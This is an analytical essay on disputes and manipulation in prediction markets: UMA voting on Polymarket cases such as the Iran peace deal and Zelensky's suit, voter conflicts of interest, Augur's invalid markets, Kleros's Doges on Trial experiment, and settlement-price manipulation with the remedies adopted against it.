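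The No side pointed to the cut of the jacket and the missing tie. It also had a precedent, because UMA had decided that a similar outfit Zelensky wore in May wasn't a suit. Another community member, posting as bluelaminate, said nothing had changed since then. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, although most people would not think of it as one.

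The voters were far less divided than the public. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes:

| Disputed proposal | Winning answer | Votes for winning answer | Votes for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market resolved to No on 8 July after $242 million of trading. UMA's voters rejected Yes every time, although The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to Yes and then flipped. The earlier "resolution" was probably a proposal that somebody disputed.

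Losing traders accused UMA whales of manipulation. The Defiant reported that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, but said there was no proof of manipulation. Even if all ten had voted against Yes and their votes were removed, Yes would still have lost by roughly eight to one or more in each round. That margin is better evidence than the word of UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, who was hardly neutral when he told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion.

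The May ruling is a simpler explanation for the result. A voter who expected others to follow it had a financial reason to follow it too. Traders seem to have expected this, since Yes never rose above 20 cents in the final window. More than 57% of the trading happened in the last six days, after the market should have settled. The deadline for Zelensky to wear a suit had passed, so many of those traders were in effect betting on how UMA would rule.

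Following precedent makes rulings more predictable but doesn't make them right. If the media's description was what counted, the voters may have repeated an error from May. But an honest voter with no shares in the market could have made the same mistake.

### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, holds a very large reserve of bitcoin. Polymarket users bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, at an average price of $77,135. This was its first sale since 2022.

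The sale took place before the deadline, but the news came out after it. More than $60 million of trading depended on which date counted. People twice proposed No, others disputed both proposals, and the question went to UMA.

Traders who had bet on Yes relied on the plain wording of the question, which was whether Strategy would sell by 31 May. The company itself said that it had. One of these traders, with the username Surprised-Legacy, had bet $19,610 and stood to receive about $200,000. Two sister markets, with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, had already settled as Yes without dispute because of the same sale.

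Polymarket disagreed in a bulletin to voters, saying that neither Strategy, nor blockchain data, nor a consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." Such a rule has a practical benefit, since it lets a market close on time without waiting for facts that may emerge months later. But it also requires traders to predict both that Strategy will sell and that someone will confirm the sale before the deadline. Here the deadline fell on a Sunday, so even a filing on the next working day was too late.

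The Defiant reported on the dispute over Polymarket's Iran peace deal market before the vote, when No was trading at 89 cents. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) later described the market's resolution as controversial. The rules could reasonably be read to support either answer, so the direction of the ruling could not show whether anyone had manipulated it.

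The analyst Eric Conner saw the dispute as part of a pattern of whales using ambiguous rules to save their positions. The Defiant cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found that roughly one in five disputes had at least one voter with a financial stake. That makes it plausible that people with a stake voted in this dispute too, but The Defiant doesn't identify any voter who held shares in the Strategy market. Surprised-Legacy had a clear interest in the result, but nobody reported that he or she voted.

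### The Iran peace deal

The dispute over peace between the United States and Iran involved more money than the others. It covered a group of contracts with different deadlines. Trading across them had passed $345 million by mid-June 2026, including about $66 million in a contract with a deadline of 15 June. The total was close to $480 million when NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) reported on the ruling in July.

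According to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, the contract required an agreement to state explicitly that the military conflict had ended or would permanently stop. A temporary ceasefire did not count. The two countries announced an agreement over the weekend before the deadline, and on Sunday night someone proposed resolving the contract to Yes.

The best evidence for Yes came from Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif. Yellow's *Polymarket Freezes $345M Iran Bet Over One Word* reports that he described the pact as an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". This was very close to the wording the rules required, but it was his description of the agreement and not necessarily its text.

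The first of the two arguments for No was about whether the deal was permanent. The published terms reopened the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days, during which the two sides would negotiate a final agreement. Traders asked how the deal could be permanent if the two sides still had to negotiate a permanent one.

The second part concerned timing. NEWSru.co.il reports that the countries signed a memorandum on 14 June, but also reports the losing bettors' argument that the official signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline. 杨 reported on 15 June that nobody had formally signed anything. Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, told CTech that the agreement had to be in writing and that "No signed document was published on that date." This argument would rule out Yes in the 15 June contract even if the agreement was permanent, but it would not support No in a contract with a later deadline.

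The voters chose Yes, which had 99% of the voting power behind it by 17 June, according to The Block. Losing bettors complained that Polymarket had ignored their repeated appeals, and Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reported that they might sue.

This is the only one of the four cases with reported evidence that particular voters had bets on the result. NEWSru.co.il describes an analysis that found at least three wallets that had bet on Yes and voted for it, which UMA's rules allow. One of the losing bettors calculated that, of the 565 voters, the seven largest holders had more than half of the votes.

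The bettors had an obvious reason to look for evidence against the ruling, although blockchain records should allow others to check it. A larger problem is that the report doesn't give the three wallets' share of the vote, so it's hard to tell what difference they made. With 99% behind Yes, they would have needed a very large share to decide the ruling. The case would look quite different if some of the seven largest holders also held Yes shares, but the report doesn't say that they did.

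UMA's voters nearly all chose the same answer, as they had over Zelensky's suit. That is surprising if they voted independently, because traders disagreed in good faith about what "permanent" meant. The public debate may have persuaded the voters, or they may all have guessed which answer would win and voted for it, as UMA's rewards encourage them to do. A lopsided result therefore isn't good evidence of manipulation or of an obvious answer.

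*Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) treats the case mainly as a failure to fit a complicated event into a Yes/No question. That seems right, but an unclear rule can also help someone manipulate a vote, because a self-interested vote is much harder to recognise when an honest person could have cast the same one. Trading also continues during a dispute, so people can buy shares after they have seen where the rule is ambiguous.

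### Do clarifications help?

If unclear rules cause disputes, the natural remedy is to clarify them. Nechepurenko studied how often and when question creators do this. They issued 1,549 clarifications, fewer than one for every hundred questions registered.

He matched the clarifications to the oracle requests they affected. One question can have several requests, so this gave 1,711 pairs. In 1,426 of them, or 83%, the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer.

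A request can exist long before the event it asks about. On the newer versions of the contract, the median time from a request to the first proposal ranged from about two days to almost nine. Most clarifications therefore came while the market was waiting for an answer, before there was a proposal to dispute, so their timing doesn't show that Polymarket usually changes the rules once a case is under way. People may already have bet when a clarification comes, and a new reading of the rules can raise or lower the value of their shares, but often nobody yet knows which side it will help.

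Polymarket's bulletin on Strategy, by contrast, was addressed to voters who already had the dispute in front of them, when everyone knew that the sale had happened in May and the filing had come in June. The only open question was which date counted, and Polymarket answered it in the bulletin. Polymarket could not override the vote, but its statement was bound to influence the voters, because they are paid for agreeing with one another and a public instruction from the platform is easy to agree on.

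In another dispute, Polymarket made the opposite decision and allowed voters to consider information that came out after the market's deadline. It did so after users asked it to step in, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification*. Some users complained that evidence from after the proposal should not count, and others thought Polymarket should have left the matter to UMA. The wording of the rules might well explain the difference between the two cases. Even so, traders can't easily predict what a late bulletin will say, which gives them a reason to lobby for one.

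A clarification is most useful when it comes before the disputed event, because traders then know what they are betting on and token holders have less to decide later. Once the facts are known, a clarification works much more like a ruling, and Polymarket becomes a second adjudicator that an interested party might try to influence. The Defiant reports nothing to suggest that anyone did so in the Strategy case. A clarification also doesn't always settle the vote. In the Ukrainian case, the voters went against Polymarket's clarification, perhaps because it came too late.

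This second route to influence needs no tokens. Anyone can argue in UMA's Discord channels or ask Polymarket for a clarification, which suggests that an AI agent with shares in a market could in principle do the same. The accounts of these four disputes do not identify any AI agent among those arguing or voting.

### Telling manipulation from ambiguity

An accusation of manipulation makes several claims, and the evidence for each can be quite different. The ruling must have been false under the rules and the facts available at the time. Someone with influence over it must have stood to gain, and that person must have changed the outcome or at least tried to. The four cases compare as follows.

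| Market | Was the ruling clearly false? | Did anyone identify voters with bets? | Could those voters, or the suspected whales, have decided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine minerals | Yes; neither a deal nor the deadline had arrived | No bet traced to the named wallet | Possibly, with help from many other votes |
| Zelensky's suit | No; both readings had support | No | Very unlikely, given the margins |
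| Strategy's bitcoin | No; either answer was defensible | Not in this market | Nothing reported to judge by |
| Iran peace deal | Not on "permanent"; more doubtful for the 15 June deadline | At least three wallets, according to losing bettors | Unlikely for the three wallets, unless they were very large |

The Ukraine ruling looks most like manipulation, because no plausible reading of the rules made an unsigned and unconfirmed deal count as an agreement. The low price beforehand suggests that traders read the rules the same way. But the manipulation is alleged, not proven. There is still no public evidence that the suspected whale had bet on Yes, and a careless vote followed by a late clarification could have produced the same result.

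In the Iran case, by contrast, some voters apparently did have bets on the outcome, but it is hard to show that they voted for an answer they knew was false. They may have bet and voted Yes because they believed it. Even so, a conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust a judge, and if such voters had controlled the result, that would have been capture.

Consistency is also some evidence, because someone who votes for money should change their reading of a rule when their bets change, while an honest voter should apply the same reading to similar cases. The vote on Zelensky's suit was consistent as a whole, since UMA had treated a similar outfit the same way in May. Comparing individual voters' votes with the shares they held in each of many disputes would be more informative. In the Ukrainian case, the most useful evidence would be a record linking the three reported accounts to Yes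 shares that their owner bought before the vote.

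## Who are the judges, and do they bet on the cases they decide?

In the Ukrainian minerals dispute, nobody could show who had cast the votes or what those voters stood to gain. In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and *Barron's* each published an analysis that used public blockchain records to try to answer such questions for many disputes.

Polymarket's website describes UMA's token holders as "an impartial arbiter" of outcomes. But *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), published in the *Journal*, reports that nothing stops them from voting on bets in which they have a personal stake. According to ReadOn's *Strange Judges*, handing disputes to scattered token holders also strengthened Polymarket's claim to be an offshore platform outside US jurisdiction. In 2022 Polymarket settled allegations by the US derivatives regulator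 that it had broken trading rules.

### How few wallets decide?

According to Coinlive's summary of Nicole and Pogkas's Bloomberg analysis, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, more than 6,400 addresses had voted in Polymarket disputes over three years, and nine of them accounted for nearly half of the voting power. The *Journal* looked at disputes one at a time and found that in most of them the ten largest wallets had more than half of the votes. *SoK* had found in October 2025 that the top five wallets controlled 45.6%.

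These measures differ, but by each of them around ten wallets hold about half of the voting power. During the dispute over Zelensky's suit, The Defiant estimated a lower share of 30% for the ten largest voters. Either the votes have become more concentrated since then or The Defiant counted them differently.

Under UMA's 65% threshold, a group with half the stake can block any answer but can't pass one alone. Bloomberg's figure doesn't show that the nine wallets ever acted as such a group. It adds up votes over three years, so some of the nine may have been active at different times.

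Coinlive also reports that the nine wallets sided with the winners in almost all disputes. Most voters probably have a similar record, so this alone doesn't show that the nine wallets control the outcomes. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". Voters can usually tell when a proposal came too early, so a large holder who reads the rules would be on the winning side in most of those cases. Showing control would require removing the nine wallets' votes from each dispute and counting how often the winning answer still had enough support to pass. The summaries of Bloomberg's analysis don't include this count.

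It is also unclear how many people the nine wallets represent. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of 588 million Polymarket trades, warns that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. The same is true of UMA's voters. For example, the startup UMA.rocks lets many token holders pool their tokens and delegate the voting to a small committee. According to ReadOn, that committee has cast around 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

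### How many voters have bets?

The *Journal* linked at least 60% of the voters active over the past year to Polymarket accounts. Having an account does not show that a voter bet on the market in dispute. The 60% is also a share of voters, not tokens, so these voters could hold most of the voting power or very little of it.

More importantly, in roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the disputed market itself, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). ReadOn puts the number of such disputes at more than 300, which implies that the *Journal* examined about 1,500 disputes or somewhat more.

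The *Barron's* article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) found a much higher rate in a smaller sample. Devor used an AI coding tool to query blockchain data on 50 markets, chosen at random from those that UMA votes had resolved over a recent four-month period. In 36 of the 50 (72%), some voters had active bets on the market, and in all 36 their votes matched their bets.

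Chance doesn't explain the gap between the *Journal*'s 20% and the *Barron's* figure of 72%, which comes from a random sample of 50 and has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%. Part of the gap could come from rulings of "too early", which don't resolve a market and so probably aren't in the *Barron's* sample. If the *Journal* included them, and if every conflict it found was in the 46% of disputes that weren't ruled "too early", its rate for those disputes would be about 43%, still well below 72%. The rest of the gap may come from how each newspaper linked voters to traders, or from the minimum bet it counted.

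Both newspapers would miss a voter who bets from a wallet with no visible link to their voting wallet. Missed bets can only lower the count, so the *Barron's* figure is probably closer to the true number for its period, provided its queries matched the wallets correctly.

Even an accurate count of disputes with "at least one" interested voter says little about how much power such voters have. Suppose that *n* people vote and that each has a bet on the market with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them has a bet is

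1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 500 voters, the chance that at least one has a bet reaches 20% when only about one voter in 2,200 has a bet, and 72% when about one in 400 does. Both headline figures could therefore describe votes in which almost everyone is disinterested, including votes in which the only interested voter holds a tenth of the tokens. The share of tokens held by voters with bets and the amount of money those voters had at stake matter most, but the published figures include neither.

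### Trump and Xi

*Barron's* examined one dispute in more detail. Polymarket ran a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Chinese president Xi Jinping in March 2026, and people traded about $12 million on it. Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the conflict, and he said he had. Chinese state media, which often report calls between the two men, never confirmed a conversation that month.

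On the evening of 29 March, the price of Yes began to climb, eventually reaching 96.5%, despite no fresh news of a conversation. Devor attributes the rise to a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote, who had announced a Yes vote on Discord.

Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to No.

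Two of the voters held shares that would pay if the answer was No, and both voted No. They had a conflict of interest, but their votes are weak evidence of corruption because Polymarket's statement supported the same answer. It is more worrying how easily one large holder moved the price with a message and Polymarket changed dozens of votes with a statement. Devor doesn't report that the large holder had any shares.

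UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Many UMA votes are lopsided, so the outcomes may well be the same after subtracting the conflicted votes. But subtracting them doesn't account for how those voters influenced others, who have a reason to follow when a large holder publicly commits to an answer.

Polymarket replied that the penalty for incorrect votes discourages people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But a voter with $50,000 staked would lose only $50. That may discourage a careless vote, but it seems unlikely to outweigh a bet of several thousand dollars.

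### Why did every vote match the bet?

The perfect match in the *Barron's* sample could have come about in at least three ways. A voter may have studied the evidence, concluded that the answer was Yes, and then bought Yes shares and voted Yes. Or the voter may have bought Yes shares first and then voted Yes to protect that bet. Or the voter may have decided how to vote and then bought matching shares while the vote was still under way, perhaps expecting other voters to vote the same way.

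Critics worry about judges voting to protect their bets. Buying shares after deciding how to vote is also a problem, even if the vote is honest, because the judge is trading on advance knowledge of part of the ruling.

Honest voters could vote in line with their bets in nearly every case. People usually bet on what they believe, and those who change their minds can sell their shares before voting and no longer count as having a bet. But honest voters would have to follow this pattern very consistently to match in all 36 markets. If each market had one voter with a bet, and each voter had a 90% chance of voting in line with it, all 36 would match only about 2% of the time. With a 95% chance, all 36 would match about 16% of the time.

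The timing of the bets would help separate these explanations. Someone who bought Yes shares weeks before the disputed event can't have chosen a side by reading the evidence about that event. A useful study would compare such early buyers with voters who held no shares in the same dispute. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the voters without shares chose No, but only 40% of the early buyers of Yes did. Both groups had access to the same evidence, so the bets would be a likely reason for the difference.

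The comparison would work best in close disputes, since there is little room for a difference when 95% of voters agree. Even then it wouldn't be conclusive, because someone who reads words like "agreement" loosely might buy Yes and later vote Yes in good faith. An outside reading of the evidence, such as the language models' verdicts that Wen and colleagues collected on UMA-resolved markets, would show which cases were clear enough to make a vote for the other side suspicious.

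Blockchain records should contain most of what such a study needs, including each wallet's trades, its votes and their timing. But if a voter bets from a second wallet, the study would wrongly count that voter as having no shares and underestimate the effect of betting. Fixing that would take records that link wallets to people, which Polymarket or the exchanges that sell UMA tokens may have.

### Does it help that so few markets reach a vote?

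Polymarket's main defence is that votes are rare. It told *Barron's* that 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the previous 12 months.

The 0.21% figure is hard to reconcile with other counts. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, Bloomberg found that UMA had resolved nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year. If those were 0.21% of the total, Polymarket would have had about 950,000 markets that year. Yet ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted only 435,672 that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Polymarket may be including markets that ACDC left out. If these include the many short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices that a data feed settles, the figure understates how often questions that need judgement go to a vote.

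A percentage of markets also counts tiny and very large markets equally. Bloomberg found that 230 contracts went to a UMA vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Outlook Money reports that those 230 contracts had more than $1 billion in trading volume, while Coinlive reports more than $10 billion.

The lower figure is almost certainly right. Polymarket handled $26.2 billion of trades in the first quarter of 2026, according to ReadOn, or about $8.7 billion a month. If Coinlive were right, fewer than 1% of the contracts would have had more trading than the whole platform in an average month. That isn't impossible, because trading in a contract can build up over a long time, but a translation error is more likely. Coinlive took the figure from Foresight News, a Chinese outlet, and Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million. A billion is ten of these units, which a translator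 could easily turn into "10 billion".

Even at $1 billion, the 230 contracts average more than $4.3 million each, compared with about $125,000 for all Polymarket markets since 2021, based on ACDC's totals. The $1 billion also equals about 11% of an average month's trading in early 2026. This comparison is rough, since it sets the lifetime volume of some contracts against one month of trading on all of them, but it suggests that the markets that go to a vote involve far more money than 0.2% implies. According to Coinlive's summary, disputes also become more frequent as the amount traded rises.

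The defence would be incomplete even if the percentage were exactly right. The percentage measures how often UMA's voters judge cases, but the complaint is about how they judge them. The voters also affect markets that never reach a vote, because people decide whether to challenge a proposal partly based on how they expect the voters to rule.

### Are traders the better judges?

UMA.rocks removed a voter known as Scout from its committee after allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but acknowledged that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. He defended this by telling the *Journal* that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest".

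He argues that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, while traders have a reason to find the correct answer. The first claim is plausible, given how little UMA pays for careful checking. People who have bet thousands of dollars on what a rule means have probably read it more carefully than anyone else.

The second half is right about people deciding what to buy. Once they own the shares, they gain if the market resolves their way, whether or not the answer is true. They still have a reason to do research, but now they need evidence for their own side. Litigants usually know more about their case than the judge does, and courts use that knowledge by letting them argue, but don't let them vote on the verdict.

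UMA's rewards weaken the argument further, because a well-informed trader may predict the majority better without being more likely to vote for the truth. Kleros, another blockchain service that settles disputes by vote, gives voters the same incentive, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

Scout's claim could be tested by comparing how often voters with and without bets were right in disputes whose answers later became clear. The three newspaper analyses don't report such a comparison. If voters with bets were right more often even when the truth went against their bets, that would be good evidence for Scout's claim. But *Barron's* found no market in its sample where anyone had voted against their own bet, so finding enough of these votes would take a much larger sample.

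He also leaves out other ways to get informed judges. Traders can post what they know on Discord, where voters without bets can read it. Research is also getting cheaper. Liu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which AI agents did web-search tasks for a few cents to about 20 cents each. At that price, a voter with no stake in the market could have a good deal of evidence within Scout's five minutes.

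Even if traders with a stake in the outcome were barred from voting, they could still lobby the people who vote. DL News reported claims from unnamed sources that two well-known bettors had joined coordinated efforts to influence outcomes. Both denied this, denied using multiple accounts to sway opinion, and accused other groups of coordinating. Polymarket's terms prohibit manipulation but don't define it, so it is unclear whether they forbid traders from asking voters for support.

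## What other ways of deciding outcomes have been manipulated?

People have also profited, or tried to, by interfering with systems that work differently from UMA, including some with no voters. In several cases they could influence the question or the evidence, so they didn't need to corrupt a judge.

### Augur's invalid markets

Peterson and colleagues designed Augur to work without a trusted operator, who might steal traders' money or resolve markets wrongly. Anyone could create a market and choose a reporter to give the first answer, which token holders could then dispute. By early 2019, some creators had found a way to profit that didn't depend on a false answer.

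Market creators on Augur took advantage of its rule for badly written questions. If a market had no clear answer, token holders were supposed to rule it invalid, and Augur then divided the money equally instead of paying the winners (The Next Web, 2019). In a Yes/No market, an equal division makes every share worth 50 cents. Someone who paid 10 cents for a share in a very unlikely answer gains 40 cents, and someone who paid 90 cents for the obvious answer loses 40 cents. A creator who had planted a flaw in the market knew to buy the cheaper shares, at the expense of people who predicted the event correctly but overlooked the flaw.

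Joey Krug, one of Augur's developers, estimated from memory that 95% of the misleading markets had a problem with the expiry date, according to BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam*. One example was a market called "Ethereum price at the end of March 2019?". Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, described a "design flaw attack" on what was probably the same market, and wrote that such cases divided token holders between those who wanted to apply the rules literally and those who took a more practical view.

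Token holders who applied the rules literally gave the creator the ruling he wanted, but if they ruled on the obvious intent, traders could no longer rely on the written terms. Penalties for false votes didn't help, because "invalid" was the true answer under the rules.

Augur already required creators to post a "validity bond", which they lost if their market turned out to be invalid. Krug told The Next Web that the formula for setting the bond "isn't working properly". Augur's second version, released in 2020, let people trade "invalid" as an outcome, so traders who spotted a flaw could bet that the market was invalid, and others could see the risk in the price.

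### Paying people to fool a jury

Kleros sends each dispute to a small jury rather than to all its token holders. Prospective jurors deposit Kleros's token, PNK, and the system selects among them at random, with larger deposits raising the chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority share what the minority forfeits, as at UMA. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

In July 2018 Kleros launched a public experiment called Doges on Trial. According to CoinDesk's *Plz No Cat* (2018), users submitted pictures of "doges", the Shiba Inu dogs of an internet meme, to a public list and posted a deposit with each one. For a day, anyone could challenge a picture by matching the deposit. A challenge went to three jurors, a first appeal to seven and a second to fifteen. Kleros promised 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) and a digital collectible to anyone who got a cat onto the list,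 and later raised the reward to 50 ether.

Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports that by 23 October 2018, people had submitted 1,035 images and challenged 135 of them. Jurors had cast 905 votes, and 155 of the 189 voting sessions, counting appeals separately, were unanimous. The pool of jurors was small, with a median of 18.5 addresses per session, and the largest depositor typically held 32% of the deposits.

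Random selection and appeals both limit what someone with less than half the deposits can do. If each depositor's chance of filling a seat equals their share of the deposits, someone with 32% gets a majority of a three-person jury about 24% of the time. The chance falls to 15% with seven jurors and 7% with fifteen, because a larger jury is more likely to reflect the whole pool. For the same reason, appeals to larger juries help anyone who holds more than half the deposits, which is why Kleros watched that share closely.

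At least one participant, Tristan Roberts, tried bribery. He submitted a picture of a cat and openly offered to pay jurors who accepted it, but told CoinDesk that he gave up because the bribes would have exceeded the reward. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* examined other attempts and concluded that the pilot had resisted bribery fairly well. This is encouraging, but Roberts's decision to give up depended on the small reward, and most users were also investors in PNK, who had reason to want the experiment to succeed. Kleros has since ruled on disputes over much larger sums, including more than $2.5 million in a market on the 2020 US presidential election.

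Kleros also checked whether jurors could profit without looking at the pictures. About 70% of the votes were for "not doge", so it calculated how a bot that always voted that way would have done. The bot would have lost about 49 more deposits than it gained. Agreeing with a unanimous jury earned nothing, because there was no minority to pay the winners, so the bot's occasional wins could not cover its losses. AI models can now recognise dogs, so they would not need this shortcut.

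The jurors were less consistent when the question was unclear. They only had to decide whether a picture contained a doge, but eleven pictures showed both a dog and a cat. Jurors accepted two of these in early August and rejected the other nine, becoming less willing to accept them over time. Kleros saw this as the beginning of a precedent. It made later rulings easier to predict, although a literal reading of the instructions supported accepting the pictures that the jurors rejected.

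### The cat that nobody challenged

An unmistakable picture of a cat eventually got onto the list. Nobody had challenged it, so no jury ever saw it. George explained in *The Challenger's Dilemma* that the submitter had not corrupted any jurors.

George, a researcher at Kleros, had a theory of why challengers might stop looking. Let *u* be the share of submissions that are false, *e* the cost of checking one, *p* the chance that a checker judges it correctly, and *C* the reward for a successful challenge. Leaving aside the cost of mistaken challenges, checking pays only if

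*u*·*p*·*C* > *e*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes 10 cents' worth of effort, a successful challenge earns $10 and the checker is always right. Checking pays only if more than 1% of submissions are false. Below that level, challengers who care only about money stop checking, and false entries begin to get through. George concluded that we can't expect a list to be free of attacks if the challengers' rewards come only from the attackers.

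In the experiment, however, the share of cats rose after 31 October, the last day on which honest submitters could qualify for a prize. That should have made checking more profitable, but George thought people had simply lost interest. Kleros planned to let users of future lists challenge entries that had already been accepted, giving them a second chance to notice mistakes. Polymarket's two-hour window depends on people paying attention too.

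Another unchallenged picture led to a dispute over the reward. A user called Ricky claimed the 50 ether for what he said was a cat, photographed from an awkward angle. Coopérative Kleros, the company behind the system, refused to pay because the picture did not "clearly display" a cat. Both sides agreed to let Kleros's jurors decide, and they sided with the company.

LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* argues that the jurors were wrong because the rule required the animal to be visible, not easy to identify. LexDAO also objects that Kleros was a party to a case in its own court, where every juror held tokens whose value depended on the project. The rule could support either reading, so the ruling doesn't prove that the jurors were biased. But they did have a conflict of interest, and appealing to a larger jury would not have removed it. Kleros' handbook, *Dispute Revolution*, similarly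 says that appeals can correct a jury that departs from what the whole pool would decide, but that the pool itself may be biased.

### A vote on what to do with the money

In April 2022 Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost around $180 million in a vote. Holders of its tokens could vote to change the project's program. Someone borrowed enough money to control the vote, approved a proposal that handed over the project's funds, and repaid the loan in the same transaction. The people who had deposited money in Beanstalk bore the loss.

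Beanstalk's vote was a governance vote, which decides what a program will do next. Such a vote has no correct answer to check the result against, and a single proposal can take everything the program holds. A dispute vote at UMA chooses between fixed answers to a question about the world, so a false result misdirects only the money that depends on that question. UMA's voting period and withdrawal delay also prevent an attacker from voting with tokens borrowed for a single transaction. Both kinds of vote share a weakness, since whoever holds the most tokens during the vote has the most influence.

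### The last ten seconds of a bitcoin bet

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A new one opened every five minutes, day and night. Chainlink's price feed, which combines data from many exchanges, settled each contract automatically, so there was no vote to corrupt or wording to dispute.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some traders moved the price of bitcoin itself. The study, by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, compares trading on Binance before and after the Polymarket contract launched. It also uses Polymarket's public records of about 243,000 wallets that traded the contract over two months.

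After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance in the final ten seconds of each five-minute betting window rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the two sides were almost even and a small change in price could decide the winner. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement reversed in the near-even windows, and about a tenth in the others. Dai and colleagues argue that real news would have had a lasting effect on the price. Because the reversal was only partial, news could still have caused some of the movement, but it is hard to see why news would arrive more often at the end of a window or during the closest contests.

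They then classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual flow at the close, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. Normally, a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a large late flow ran against it in one of these windows, it lost 34% of the time. This comparison alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any big late price move, honest or not, will make the favored side lose more often.

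The trades could be innocent hedging, since a trader who has sold the contract to other people might buy bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues reply that such a trader would build up the position gradually during the window and would have little left to hedge once one side was almost certain to win. Yet large late orders overturned some of those nearly decided contracts.

In the manipulated windows, 821 wallets together gained $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. The 821 wallets roughly broke even the rest of the time. The total is much less well established than the trading pattern. Dai and colleagues identified the wallets by their profits, not by direct evidence of intent, so the method was bound to find a group of winners. Singapore Management University also reported that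 an earlier version of the estimate put the transfer from ordinary to more sophisticated traders at only about $1.28 million.

### Making the price harder to move

One of the two remedies Dai and colleagues propose is to give each contract a longer window. Ordinary trading then has time to move the price away from its starting point, so a late push is less likely to change the outcome. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract supports this. It settled by the same rule, but order flow before its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

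The difference is larger than the extra time alone would suggest. If bitcoin's price moves at random, it typically ends √3, or about 1.7, times as far from its starting point after fifteen minutes as after five, so a push of a given size would decide the outcome a little more than half as often. Pushing the price may stop being worthwhile once it works too rarely, or the two contracts may attract different traders.

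The other remedy is to settle contracts on an average price instead of the final one. If someone raises the price by *d* for the last *t* seconds of a *T*-second averaging period, the average rises by only *d*·*t*/*T*. A ten-second push therefore moves a one-minute average a sixth as much as it moves the final price. The exchange operator CME Group already settles its hourly event contracts on averages of this kind.

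Polymarket switched to average prices on 7 August 2026, about three weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version, and extended the average for the five-minute contract to 60 seconds a week later. Dai and colleagues found that the pattern on Binance then largely disappeared, and they saw no sign of traders spreading their orders over the full minute instead. A group of 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the switch made $8,000 in the next 79. Their winnings would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because people selected for past winnings usually do worse afterwards. The change in trading on Binance is better evidence that averaging worked, since it doesn't depend on selecting past winners.

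### A map, a weather station and a reporter

A bitcoin price comes from many exchanges, but some markets rely on a single map, instrument or news report to decide their outcome. The people who produce that source may not want it used this way.

In November 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. It relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to decide the outcome. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map briefly showed a Russian advance that never happened, and that the market resolved before the advance disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* put the bets at $1.3 million. Traders who had bet against a capture lost,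 although Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town.

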